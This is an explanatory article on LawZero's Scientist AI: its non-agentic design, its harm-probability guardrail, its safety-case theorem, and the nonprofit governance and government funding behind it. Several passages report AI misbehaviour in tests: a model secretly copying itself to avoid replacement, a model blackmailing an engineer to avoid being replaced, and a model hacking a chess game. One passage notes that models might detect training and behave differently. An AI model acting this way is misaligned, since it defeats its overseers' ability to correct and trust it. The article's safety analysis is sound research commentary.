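# LawZero and nonprofit control of Scientist AI

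## What is LawZero, and what is it trying to build?

LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal that works to make advanced AI safe. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems), launched it on 3 June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict events and give honest probabilities, without acting in the world or trying to please its users.

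A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners or insiders. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) said it chose this form to insulate its work from market and government pressures that could compromise safety. Donors paid for the early work. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

### How LawZero began

Bengio's research helped make today's AI possible, and for a long time he treated its catastrophic risks as remote. In an open letter to AI researchers in October, Bengio (2026) called this motivated reasoning and said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. After the release of ChatGPT, he could no longer reason this way. In 2023 he began to study how to build very capable AI that will not harm people, whether on its own or because someone tells it to.

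Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, incubated the project and stayed on as LawZero's operating partner. At launch, the technical team had more than 15 researchers.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cites several alarming test results. One model, on learning that a new version would replace it, covertly copied its code into the system where that version would run. Anthropic's Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model, facing defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win. These results show what a model can do under pressure, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio wants to design AI so that this kind of behaviour doesn't arise, while most developers try to train it away afterwards.

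### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

The design starts from a definition of agency. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, treat agency as a matter of degree and rest it on three pillars:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
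- **Goal-directedness** is having preferences about how the world turns out. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** covers learning, memory and reasoning.

LawZero wants to make AI as intelligent as it can while limiting the AI's affordances and goal-directedness. "Non-agentic" here means that the AI has no goals of its own and little or no means of acting in the world.

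Affordances are an easier pillar to limit than goals, because the developer decides what to connect the system to, while goals can arise without anyone putting them in. Developers train current models to continue human-written text, then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model can pick up human drives from the text and learn from the rewards to steer people. They call the result implicit agency and propose a countermeasure for each source.

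To keep the system from imitating people, LawZero would change its training data. Most text would be recorded as a claim that a particular person made at a particular place and time. For example, the data would say that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would be recorded as plain facts. The system would treat other claims as hypotheses and estimate whether they are true as part of explaining why someone made them. If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would drift towards saying so too, while Scientist AI ought to learn more about the people who say it. Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

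LawZero calls this step contextualisation. It matters because a user would ask in the factual form ("is X true?") and needs an estimate of the truth, not a guess at what a person would say. Yet outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the training data would be in the "someone said X" form, so the factual form might not keep its intended meaning in subjects such as politics or psychology. Bengio and colleagues answer that training would force the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation every time someone asserts X, so it would practise using the factual form in every subject. They also assume that facts usually explain many people's statements more economically than anything else does, a premise they say experiments must check.

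They would change the training signal to guard against steering. The system learns from a fixed body of data, and its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit that data. Nothing that happens after someone uses an answer can raise or lower the score, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. This excludes rewards for user approval and subtler feedback, such as keeping whichever version of the model led to the best results after release.

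Predictions can change what they predict. An election forecast may sway voters, for example, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero's remedy is to train the system on hypothetical questions such as "if you were to answer 60%, how probable would the event then be?" and to use separate, inspectable code to choose which answer to release. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypotheticals is still an open problem.

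The last piece is a division of labour between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and chains of reasoning, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them (the Explainer and the Predictor in the technical paper). For an unproven mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch a proof and the estimator would judge how likely each step is to hold. The combined result could justify more confidence than a direct guess. The generator may be misleading or even self-serving as long as the estimator is neutral, much as a referee can check a proof without trusting its author.

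### From a probability to a decision

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to be harmful and blocks it if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose a company's coding agent asks to delete some old database files. The guardrail asks for two estimates: the probability of serious data loss if the agent goes ahead, and the probability if it does not. Say these are 2% and 0.1% (the numbers are invented). The simplest rule would compare the 2% with a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues use a refinement that measures how much the action adds to the risk. They take the odds of harm, $p/(1-p)$, in each case and compute the difference of the logarithms:

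$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 3.0$$

If the operator has set the threshold at 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7, the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the agent then proposes to back up the files first, the estimated probability of loss falls to 0.15%, the difference falls to 0.4, and the guardrail allows the action.

With the same threshold of 1, this rule blocks an action that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, yet allows one that raises a risk from 50% to 70%. So it suits rare catastrophes better than dangers that are already likely. It also needs a safe default. Bengio and colleagues wrote it for withholding an answer, which is usually harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through a task can do damage. Many small approvals can also add up to a large risk, so a real deployment would need a limit on total risk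 as well as on each step. Bengio and colleagues leave the method for setting that total limit to future work.

People have to choose what counts as harm and how much of it to accept. Bengio and colleagues leave both choices to the designers, so whoever controls Scientist AI controls these settings. The guardrail is also separate code wrapped around the predictor, so someone with a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run the predictor without it. LawZero's legal form therefore matters to the safety of the design. Without a mission lock, a legal or contractual rule that makes an organisation's purpose hard to change, the next directors could choose differently.

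Besides guarding other companies' agents, Scientist AI is meant to help scientists generate and weigh hypotheses, for instance in medicine, and to be used in research on building still more capable AI safely (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). In his account of the launch, Bengio says the later aim is to make the predictor a base for AI agents that are safe in themselves, without depending on an outside check.

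### What the published work establishes

The February 2025 paper is an argument and a research plan, written without equations. Its boldest claim is that Scientist AI should become less prone to deception as it is trained with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models become more prone to it. They expect Scientist AI to differ because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing brings the system closer to it. This guarantee holds only in the limit, which no real system will reach. If they are right, though, LawZero needs a lot of computing to make its system safe, as well as to keep up with its rivals.

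The March 2026 overview added the mechanisms described above and an informal argument for them. A network has no coherent goals when it starts training with random settings, and it would have none at the ideal endpoint, a disinterested predictor. The danger is that it could acquire some during training.

The July 2026 safety case is an attempt to bound that danger mathematically. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their error in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the random starting point, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

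$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the result depends nearly entirely on the claim that $C$ and $R$ are small. The argument for a small $C$ is consequence invariance: nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training should concentrate on them only by accident. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The example given is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

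That number is so extreme because it treats the mistakes as independent, an assumption one would expect to fail. A single shared flaw, such as a tendency to underrate one kind of harm, could produce thousands of the mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the relevant errors are penalized only lightly in training. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. Adversarial testing could show that $R$ is too large, but failing to find dangerous predictors would not prove that $R$ is small.

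The random starting point also matters. Starting from an existing language model would be cheaper, but such a model has already learned from uncontextualised human text, so the claim that dangerous predictors are rare at the start would need a new defence.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the risk that the predictor itself is misaligned. It does not cover errors from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language release about the paper, describes such agents as a direction of current research. The theorem also takes for granted that the ideal probabilities would be good enough to run a guardrail on, and a gap in the data could make that false. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not give a finished algorithm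 for carrying it out.

### What exists so far

Most of LawZero's published work is theory. The one experiment on its research page tested other organisations' models, not Scientist AI. The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers also switch off parts of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently during training.

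LawZero has begun work on the system. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In December 2026, LawZero still described the system as under development. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

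## Why give control of such a system to a nonprofit?

Whoever runs an AI that has no goals of its own can still use it to pursue theirs. If LawZero succeeds, its directors will control a system that gives accurate probabilities about nearly anything, including which weapon is likely to work and which rumour would keep voters at home. LawZero's safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, where the owner's intentions matter most.

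### How the mission could drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from its stated purpose. At LawZero it could begin without any change to the model, because the owner would only have to ask it different questions. An honest forecaster is as useful for planning a military strike or breaking up an opposition party as for choosing a cancer drug. The guardrail gives no protection against such uses if the people asking the questions also decide what counts as harm.

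The owner could also turn the predictor into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. Scientist AI is supposed to answer each query with no memory of earlier ones, but it can follow a plan over time if someone adds its earlier answers and new observations to each query. For example, a program could ask which action would most increase a firm's sales, take that action, record what happened and ask again. This requires no retraining. People might not recognise it as drift, since LawZero itself hopes to build safe agents on the predictor one day.

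More training would do deeper damage. A later management could train the finished weights further, rewarding completed tasks or returning customers, as other developers do. This would end the consequence invariance that the safety argument depends on. The resulting product would probably sell better. Bengio (2023) wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that an AI unable to act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. The product could keep its name and interface, so customers might not notice that they no longer had the same reason to trust it.

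### Bengio's argument for the form

That essay, from almost two years before LawZero opened, sets out the case for nonprofit control at length. Bengio proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money, that would build safe AI to defend people against rogue AI. He argued that a company's investors expect rising revenue and push for more market share, so the company keeps its discoveries from competitors and gives up some safety to get ahead. In his October 2026 letter, Bengio makes a similar complaint that safety work at today's AI companies sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and he writes that LawZero has no shareholders to answer to.

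Bengio is nearly as wary of governments. In his 2023 essay, he warns that a state may fund AI research to dominate other countries or its own political opponents. He therefore wanted several democracies to negotiate the funding together, under rules that forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. In Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, he says no single person, company "or even one government" should decide what to do with superintelligence. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk separate from loss of control to a rogue AI.

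Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. He said LawZero's board would have to decide whom to work with and how to keep the method from becoming "a tool of domination".

These are mostly arguments against other owners. They are good reasons to keep out shareholders and to avoid depending on one state, but they don't show why a nonprofit's directors would behave any better. Economists and lawyers have a theory about why they would.

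### Hansmann's theory

The theory comes from *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call it the leading economic explanation of why nonprofits exist. It starts from what Hansmann called contract failure, in which buyers cannot judge what they are getting or bargain over it. For example, a patient in an emergency can't compare hospitals. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief in a distant country and cannot easily see whether the food arrives.

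A company in that position can deliver less than it promised and pay the savings to its owners. A nonprofit can also deliver less, but it isn't allowed to pay the savings to the people who control it. This rule, the non-distribution constraint, reduces the reward for cheating but doesn't rule it out.

A small model (a sketch of the logic, not Hansmann's own) shows how much depends on the amounts. Suppose a laboratory can save $S$ by skipping safety tests that no customer will ever see. A company's owner can keep all of $S$. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy only a fraction $f$ of it, through a higher salary, say, or a larger staff. Let $D$ be the value of everything that deters cheating, such as conscience and the risk of discovery. The owner cheats if $S > D$, and the head of the nonprofit cheats only if

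$$fS > D.$$

Suppose $f$ is a tenth and $D$ is worth one million dollars. If cheating saves two million, the owner cheats and the head of the nonprofit doesn't. If it saves 20 million, both do. Deterrence may well grow with the stakes, so this example doesn't prove anything about LawZero, but it shows why a constraint that works for a nursing home might fail in a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* describes the nonprofit form as a "crude but effective" way to protect consumers, and its crudeness matters more as the sums rise.

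### Does the theory fit an AI laboratory?

One reason to give control to a nonprofit is that customers can't easily judge how reliable a guardrail is. If one guardrail misses a catastrophic action once in a million checks and another does so once in ten million, a customer that checks 100,000 actions a year would see no misses in about 90% of years with the first and about 99% with the second. It could use either for years without learning which it had bought. But it would notice at once if a guardrail kept blocking harmless work. A seller therefore has a reason to please customers by loosening the guardrail.

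Outside experts could do somewhat better than customers. Anyone can check the algebra in LawZero's safety case, but outsiders can't judge whether its assumptions hold without knowing how LawZero actually trained the system. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recommends that states require independent audits, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. If such audits became routine and reliable, buyers would need to rely less on the seller's legal form. Hwang and Lund describe a similar change in higher education, where parents can now learn from rankings much of what they once had to take on trust.

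The theory also fits LawZero's current backers better than its future customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that Hansmann was wrong to treat donors and customers alike, because contract failure describes only the donors' problem. LawZero's donors, and the two governments that now support it, are paying for safety that other people will enjoy, much like donors to famine relief. A company that buys a guardrail for its own agents can at least run tests, demand a warranty or switch suppliers, though the arithmetic above suggests that tests for rare disasters would have to be very large.

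A bigger gap concerns people who are neither donors nor customers. If a defence ministry buys predictions to plan an attack, it gets what it paid for, so no contract has failed, and the victims were never party to one. The non-distribution constraint removes the shareholders who would profit from the sale, but a nonprofit may still earn money, and its directors might want the revenue for research. LawZero would need a binding rule about purpose to stop them, because limits on distributing profits would still allow the sale.

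People also cheat for reasons other than money. Bengio fell into motivated reasoning as a university professor, with no shareholders pressing him. LawZero's researchers could overrate the safety of Scientist AI in the same way, and the non-distribution constraint would do nothing to prevent it.

If they did, few outsiders would be well placed to object. Hwang and Lund point out that a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out bad managers, that the American state attorneys general who supervise nonprofits generally lack the resources and incentives to do so carefully, and that donors may not pay close attention. They also cite a 2008 study of nonprofits' advertising in which Anup Malani and Guy David argued against treating nonprofit status as a sign of quality.

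Yet nonprofits and the companies they control do well even in beer and furniture, where customers can easily judge the product. Hwang and Lund conclude that contract failure can't fully explain this success. In their view, a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholder control because it gives managers a direction, motivates staff and leads people connected with the organisation to defend its mission. This works only if people believe in the purpose, and giving up profit helps to convince them.

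This may describe LawZero better than Hansmann's theory does. Customers could not see a switch to training on outcomes, but the researchers running the training would know about it, and people who had joined for the mission would have a reason to object. How much their objections mattered would depend on the directors and on whether LawZero remained a nonprofit. Hwang and Lund's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) includes OpenAI among its examples of nonprofit enterprise, with the words "for now".

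### The case for a company

According to Goldman, OpenAI and Anthropic believe that they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. There is a serious argument for this view, since a safe design changes little if nobody adopts it, and companies already have the customers. Bengio conceded in 2023 that a for-profit organisation could probably raise money faster and from more sources, and he acknowledged in his 2026 letter that employees of the leading companies have far more information and resources than the public. LawZero expects more computing to make its system safer, so a shortage of capital is also a safety problem.

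In the interview, Bengio replied that people who need to see their work as good don't allow themselves certain thoughts. That may explain why someone holds the companies' view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. In his letter, he also rejects the claims that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat its less scrupulous rivals. He argues that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

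His argument about incentives is stronger. A company that earns its money from agents has little reason to spend heavily on a system designed to have no agency, and a strong reason to add agency once the system works. If a non-agentic predictor is worth building, somebody with other incentives probably has to build it. But LawZero is still short of capital. Bengio wrote in a 2023 essay that defensive AI should surpass the intelligence of the rogue AI it fights, and a nonprofit far behind the frontier would not meet that standard.

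### The case for public AI

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of American technology firms early access to its Claude Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Bengio told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that it made no sense for private individuals to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. But a nonprofit's directors are private individuals too. Its donors are self-selected, many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, and voters can't remove either group.

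Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, propose public ownership instead. They want Canada to work towards a fully open public model and stop treating its $2-billion computing strategy as a way to attract private capital. According to a summary on the site of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *OpenAI has shown it cannot be trusted. Canada needs nationalized, public AI* (2026), they see such a model as public infrastructure and cite Apertus, a Swiss public model, as an example. They criticize the big AI companies, but an objection to unelected control also applies to a charity.

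The strongest reason to choose a nonprofit is that ownership by one state would bring back the danger Bengio wanted to avoid. A government can lose an election to people who would use the system against their opponents, and those people would inherit the weights. A national electorate also excludes many of the people at risk. If Canada owned the system, Canadian voters could hold their government to account for harm to Canadians, but people in other countries would have no vote.

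But public money and independent management can go together. Future of Good's *Could a national, public 'CanGPT' be Canada's answer to ChatGPT?* compares public AI with the BBC and the CBC, broadcasters that governments created to make a new technology serve democratic needs. Both have public funding and editorial independence, which is close to what Bengio proposed for his laboratories. The commitment from Canada and Germany moves LawZero towards that model, although he had imagined a coalition of more than two governments.

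Bengio looks to regulation for democratic control. He told Nolan that an agency should oversee decisions like the one about Mythos, and in October he joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A regulator could bind LawZero without owning it. But for now this answer depends on government regulation that Bengio, writing in the same month, said he doesn't expect to be sufficient in time. Be Giant describes LawZero's AI as answerable to public institutions. Grants give governments some leverage, but they give voters no direct say in how LawZero uses its system.

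### The case for open release

LawZero could avoid the question of who should control the weights by publishing them. Nobody could then capture the only copy, and no later board could take the system away from the public. Outsiders could test the model themselves, which would reduce the contract failure that made the nonprofit form attractive. Bengio has raised the concern behind this proposal himself, warning in his 2023 essay that restricting the most dangerous systems to a few laboratories could give the people who run them excessive power.

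He nevertheless argues against open release of the most capable models. He told Nolan that users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, though he still sees democratic benefits in openness. The objection is especially strong for Scientist AI, because anyone with the weights could run the predictor without its guardrail, build the loop that turns it into an agent, or train it on outcomes. A nonprofit board might allow one of these, but open release would let everyone try all of them, and LawZero could not recall the copies.

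The 2023 essay said that laboratories should keep much of their defensive research confidential, but this secrecy would make their safety claims harder to check and leave the public more dependent on the directors' good faith. LawZero has been more open about its theory than the essay advised. The audits that Noema recommends offer a compromise for the weights, because inspectors could examine the system without the weights being released to everyone else.

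Bengio originally proposed to address exclusive control by having several laboratories in different countries share their progress, so that if one failed or fell into the wrong hands, the others would have systems of similar power. LawZero is a single laboratory, and until it has such partners, it would be the kind of single point of failure his essay warned about.

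## Who pays for LawZero, and what influence does the money bring?

LawZero has no shares, so an investor can't buy control of it. Private donors funded its first year, and the governments of Canada and Germany have now promised up to six times as much as all the donations LawZero has announced. Funders on that scale can influence LawZero without owning any part of it, because it will need more money later.

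### Donations and government commitments

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million. *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* (McIntyre, 2025) names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the funders. The others included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving; and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

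Bengio told Axios that this money would cover the basic research for about 18 months, until about December 2026. That is roughly US$20 million a year for a team that had about 15 people and planned to hire many more. He didn't expect trouble raising the next round and named governments as possible backers.

LawZero (2025) next announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, on 25 August 2025. It said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks (standard tests) and algorithms, and brought the total raised to over US$35 million. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. The difference between this total and the previous one suggests around US$5 million, but both totals are rounded, and other donors may have given money in between.

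The government money grew out of a wider partnership between Canada and Germany. In December 2025 the two countries announced a Digital Alliance that covers, among other things, large language models and new AI algorithms (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). On 14 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent in Munich that identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

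Five days later, Solomon said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives no amount, and LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. It was starting a campaign to grow to over 200 staff. By July it had about 40. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, said in an interview for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that it could reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later. He was asking the federal government to help pay for that growth and for computing.

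On 16 September 2026, the two governments announced funding of up to C$300 million. LawZero will use it to hire researchers and obtain large-scale computing, and plans to open an office in Berlin, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*.

To compare these sums, take an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar. The donors' US$35 million is then C$49 million. If the governments pay everything they have promised, their share of all the money announced is

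$$\frac{300}{300+49} \approx 86\%,$$

or about six-sevenths. If they pay only half, their share is still 75%. For private donors to match the full commitment, they would have to give another C$251 million, about five times what they have given so far. The calculation leaves out the computing that NVIDIA donated in July 2026 and any gifts that LawZero hasn't announced.

In his October letter, Bengio puts the governments' commitment at "more than $200 million" without naming a currency. This fits the C$300 million if he meant US dollars, so the commitment probably hasn't shrunk.

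### What the headline figure leaves open

The words "up to" make the figure a maximum. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, writes that LawZero has "secured" C$300 million, which is stronger wording than LawZero's own release uses. Fortin's report of the announcement does not give the split between the two countries, the payment period or the name of a programme. It also does not specify whether the money is a grant or a loan, or whether any of it depends on results.

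There is only weak evidence of Canada's share of the funding. A web summary of a Globe and Mail story, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites an unnamed source who said more than $100 million was under discussion in February. The joint announcement came seven months later, and the final deal may be quite different.

How closely Canada's federal government can oversee LawZero's spending depends partly on whether the payment is a grant or a contribution. The recipient of a grant has to qualify for it but doesn't normally have to account for how it spends the money. A contribution comes with an agreement that sets performance conditions, and the government can audit the recipient. A ceiling makes more sense for a contribution, because the final sum would depend on LawZero's costs or progress, but this is only a guess from the wording.

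The federal AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing for Canadian AI developers, is an unlikely source of the money, although it is also worth C$300 million. According to *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*, a review by the law firm Bennett Jones, applicants must be for-profit companies, so LawZero could not apply in its own name. A rule like this gives a nonprofit a reason to set up a for-profit company, even if the officials who wrote the rule never thought about nonprofits.

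### How funders influence an organisation they don't own

The governments' strongest influence probably comes from deciding whether to renew the funding. If they paid the full C$300 million evenly over a hypothetical five years, LawZero would receive C$60 million a year. Everything private donors have given since the launch would cover about ten months at that rate, and LawZero has presumably spent much of it already. Once LawZero has hired hundreds of people and signed contracts for computing, it can't quickly shrink to a size that donors alone could support. Its directors would know this whenever a ministry made a request, even if the ministry didn't mention the budget.

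A government's power to influence LawZero by withholding money depends partly on when it pays. It can't withhold money it has already paid, so a large advance payment would leave LawZero fairly free until the money ran out. Yearly instalments would let officials decide each year whether to keep paying, and an election or a budget cut could stop the money even if LawZero had done nothing wrong.

If instalments depend on milestones, good milestones will be hard to choose because the progress that matters most at LawZero is hard to measure. An official can easily check whether it has opened an office, installed its machines or released a product, but it is much harder to check whether dangerous predictors are as rare as the safety case assumes. If a large payment depended on the product demonstration planned for 2027, the team would have a reason to save time by starting from an existing language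 model, even though that would weaken the safety case. A well-chosen milestone could discourage that shortcut. For instance, the governments could release money only after outside experts had examined how LawZero trained its system, which would give the public some of the scrutiny that customers can't provide.

Funders can also restrict money to a purpose. The Gates Foundation paid for benchmarks and algorithms, and its grants usually carry conditions on who gets access to the results. A restriction does little harm when it covers work the organisation would have done anyway, because it can move its other money elsewhere. But when one source provides most of the budget, there is little other money to move. If the governments restricted all their money to, say, computing in Canada and jobs in Berlin, LawZero would have only the seventh of its funding that comes from donors for everything else.

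Decisions about location are harder to reverse. LawZero will put part of its computing infrastructure in Canada, in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Researchers can move to another country more easily than a data centre can, and Canadian law applies to machines in Canada whoever paid for them. But without public money, LawZero would probably depend more on American cloud companies, some of which build or finance the agents it wants to guard against.

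The ministers' main stated aim is sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The Government of Canada says its partnership with Germany is meant to reduce "strategic technology dependencies", and in the same release Solomon called AI foundational to economic strength and national security. Riehl reports that when the funding came in September, Solomon said investing in Scientist AI would help ensure the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". LawZero, by contrast, describes AI as a global public good.

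While LawZero is still building the system, these aims mostly agree, since researchers in Montréal and Berlin serve both. They could conflict once the system works. Canada might want its own ministries and companies to have priority when computing is scarce, or its defence department might ask for forecasts that LawZero thought too dangerous to give. The ministers' remarks describe aims that may not appear in the funding agreement, but they indicate what the governments hope to get and might be disappointed not to have received by the time the funding is up for renewal.

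### Is LawZero still insulated from governments?

LawZero has said it is a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". Most of its announced money comes from two governments, and LawZero doesn't seem to have explained publicly how this fits with that aim.

The commitment is consistent with Bengio's earlier statements, though. He named governments as possible backers on the day of the launch, and his 2023 essay had proposed laboratories with mostly public funding. His warning to Axios was about sole control of superintelligence, and he called for "very strong checks and balances". On this view, public money is acceptable as long as no single state has control.

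Being a nonprofit protects LawZero much less from government pressure than from market pressure. Investors can influence a company through their shares, but LawZero has no shares. A government can regulate or stop funding a nonprofit as easily as a company. Any protection from pressure by the Canadian and German governments has to come from other safeguards, such as cash reserves, a wider range of funders or a written promise that officials will not interfere in research.

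Having two government funders somewhat reduces LawZero's dependence on either one. If they split the C$300 million equally, each would provide about 43% of the announced money, and LawZero could survive the loss of one, though with painful cuts. But the two governments are not really independent of each other. They act under a joint declaration with shared aims, so they might well push in the same direction on a question such as priority for domestic companies. Under Bengio's 2023 proposal, the funding governments would have agreed not to use the laboratories for military or economic dominance. Canada and Germany instead presented their partnership in February as a matter of economic security, competitiveness and democratic resilience, aims that don't amount to dominance but don't rule it out.

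LawZero also has some power over its funders. Solomon has appeared at public events with Bengio and, when he presented Canada's AI strategy in June, mentioned LawZero alongside Cohere, a Toronto AI company worth US$6.8 billion (Patriquin). A public dispute with Bengio would embarrass a minister who has tied a national strategy to the world's most-cited computer scientist. This power is more Bengio's than LawZero's, and it would weaken if he retired or a new government wanted to distance itself from its predecessor's projects.

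There is little evidence so far of how LawZero behaves under pressure from a government. Three weeks after the announcement, Bengio wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time, so the funding has not stopped him from criticizing governments publicly. But he was criticizing governments in general, which probably did not hurt his relations with the Canadian or German government. An open dispute with either government over something it wanted from Scientist AI would be a much better test.

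### Do the early donors have too much in common?

Several early donors worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute had all funded work on this risk for years before LawZero existed. One objection is that a small, wealthy circle is deciding which of AI's dangers deserve leading researchers' attention, while harms already happening, such as biased hiring software, receive less. A laboratory whose donors expect a catastrophe may also be slow to report that the danger is smaller than they think.

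There is little sign that these donors changed what LawZero does. Bengio turned to AI safety in 2023 and began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024, about a year before the launch. The donors probably chose him because they already agreed with him. McIntyre quotes broader aims from the launch, which cover algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. The Gates Foundation's grant suggests a different interest, since LawZero presented that work as useful for drug discovery as well as for guardrails.

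Still, agreement between donors and researchers doesn't fully answer the objection. Donors shape a field by choosing whom to fund, even if they never give an instruction. People with similar beliefs are also less likely to question an assumption they share. And donors who think alike may all decide at the same time that another approach to safety is more promising, in which case LawZero could lose much of its private income within a year or two.

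Outsiders can't measure how concentrated the private money is. LawZero lists its donors on its website, but the size of the Gates grant is undisclosed. The list also includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for individual donors and makes grants on their advice, so its name doesn't necessarily identify the person behind a gift.

One argument for having donors like these is that people who gave because they feared uncontrolled AI agents would be among the first to complain if LawZero turned its predictor into a commercial agent. A government that gave money for jobs and national capability might welcome the change, as long as the agent was Canadian or German. As the donors' share of the budget falls to about a seventh, the criticism that they dominate LawZero becomes weaker, but LawZero also loses some of the funders most likely to defend its original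 purpose.

### The plan for "billions more"

In his October letter, Bengio wrote that LawZero has "a plan to secure billions more". It is unclear who would provide the money or on what terms. Even US$2 billion, the least that "billions" could mean, would be about eight times all the funding announced so far and nearly 60 times what private donors have given. A few very rich people could pay that much, but LawZero would then depend on them even more than it now depends on two governments.

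Sales might eventually supply part of LawZero's funding. Patriquin describes a team already working on products to sell, although it has not decided what they will be. Ramadori said that if every other model became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the staff would still open champagne. That is the right attitude for a nonprofit, and it would be easier to keep while sales paid for only a small part of the budget. Sales revenue would make LawZero less dependent on ministers but give customers more influence, and customers have a reason to want a looser guardrail.

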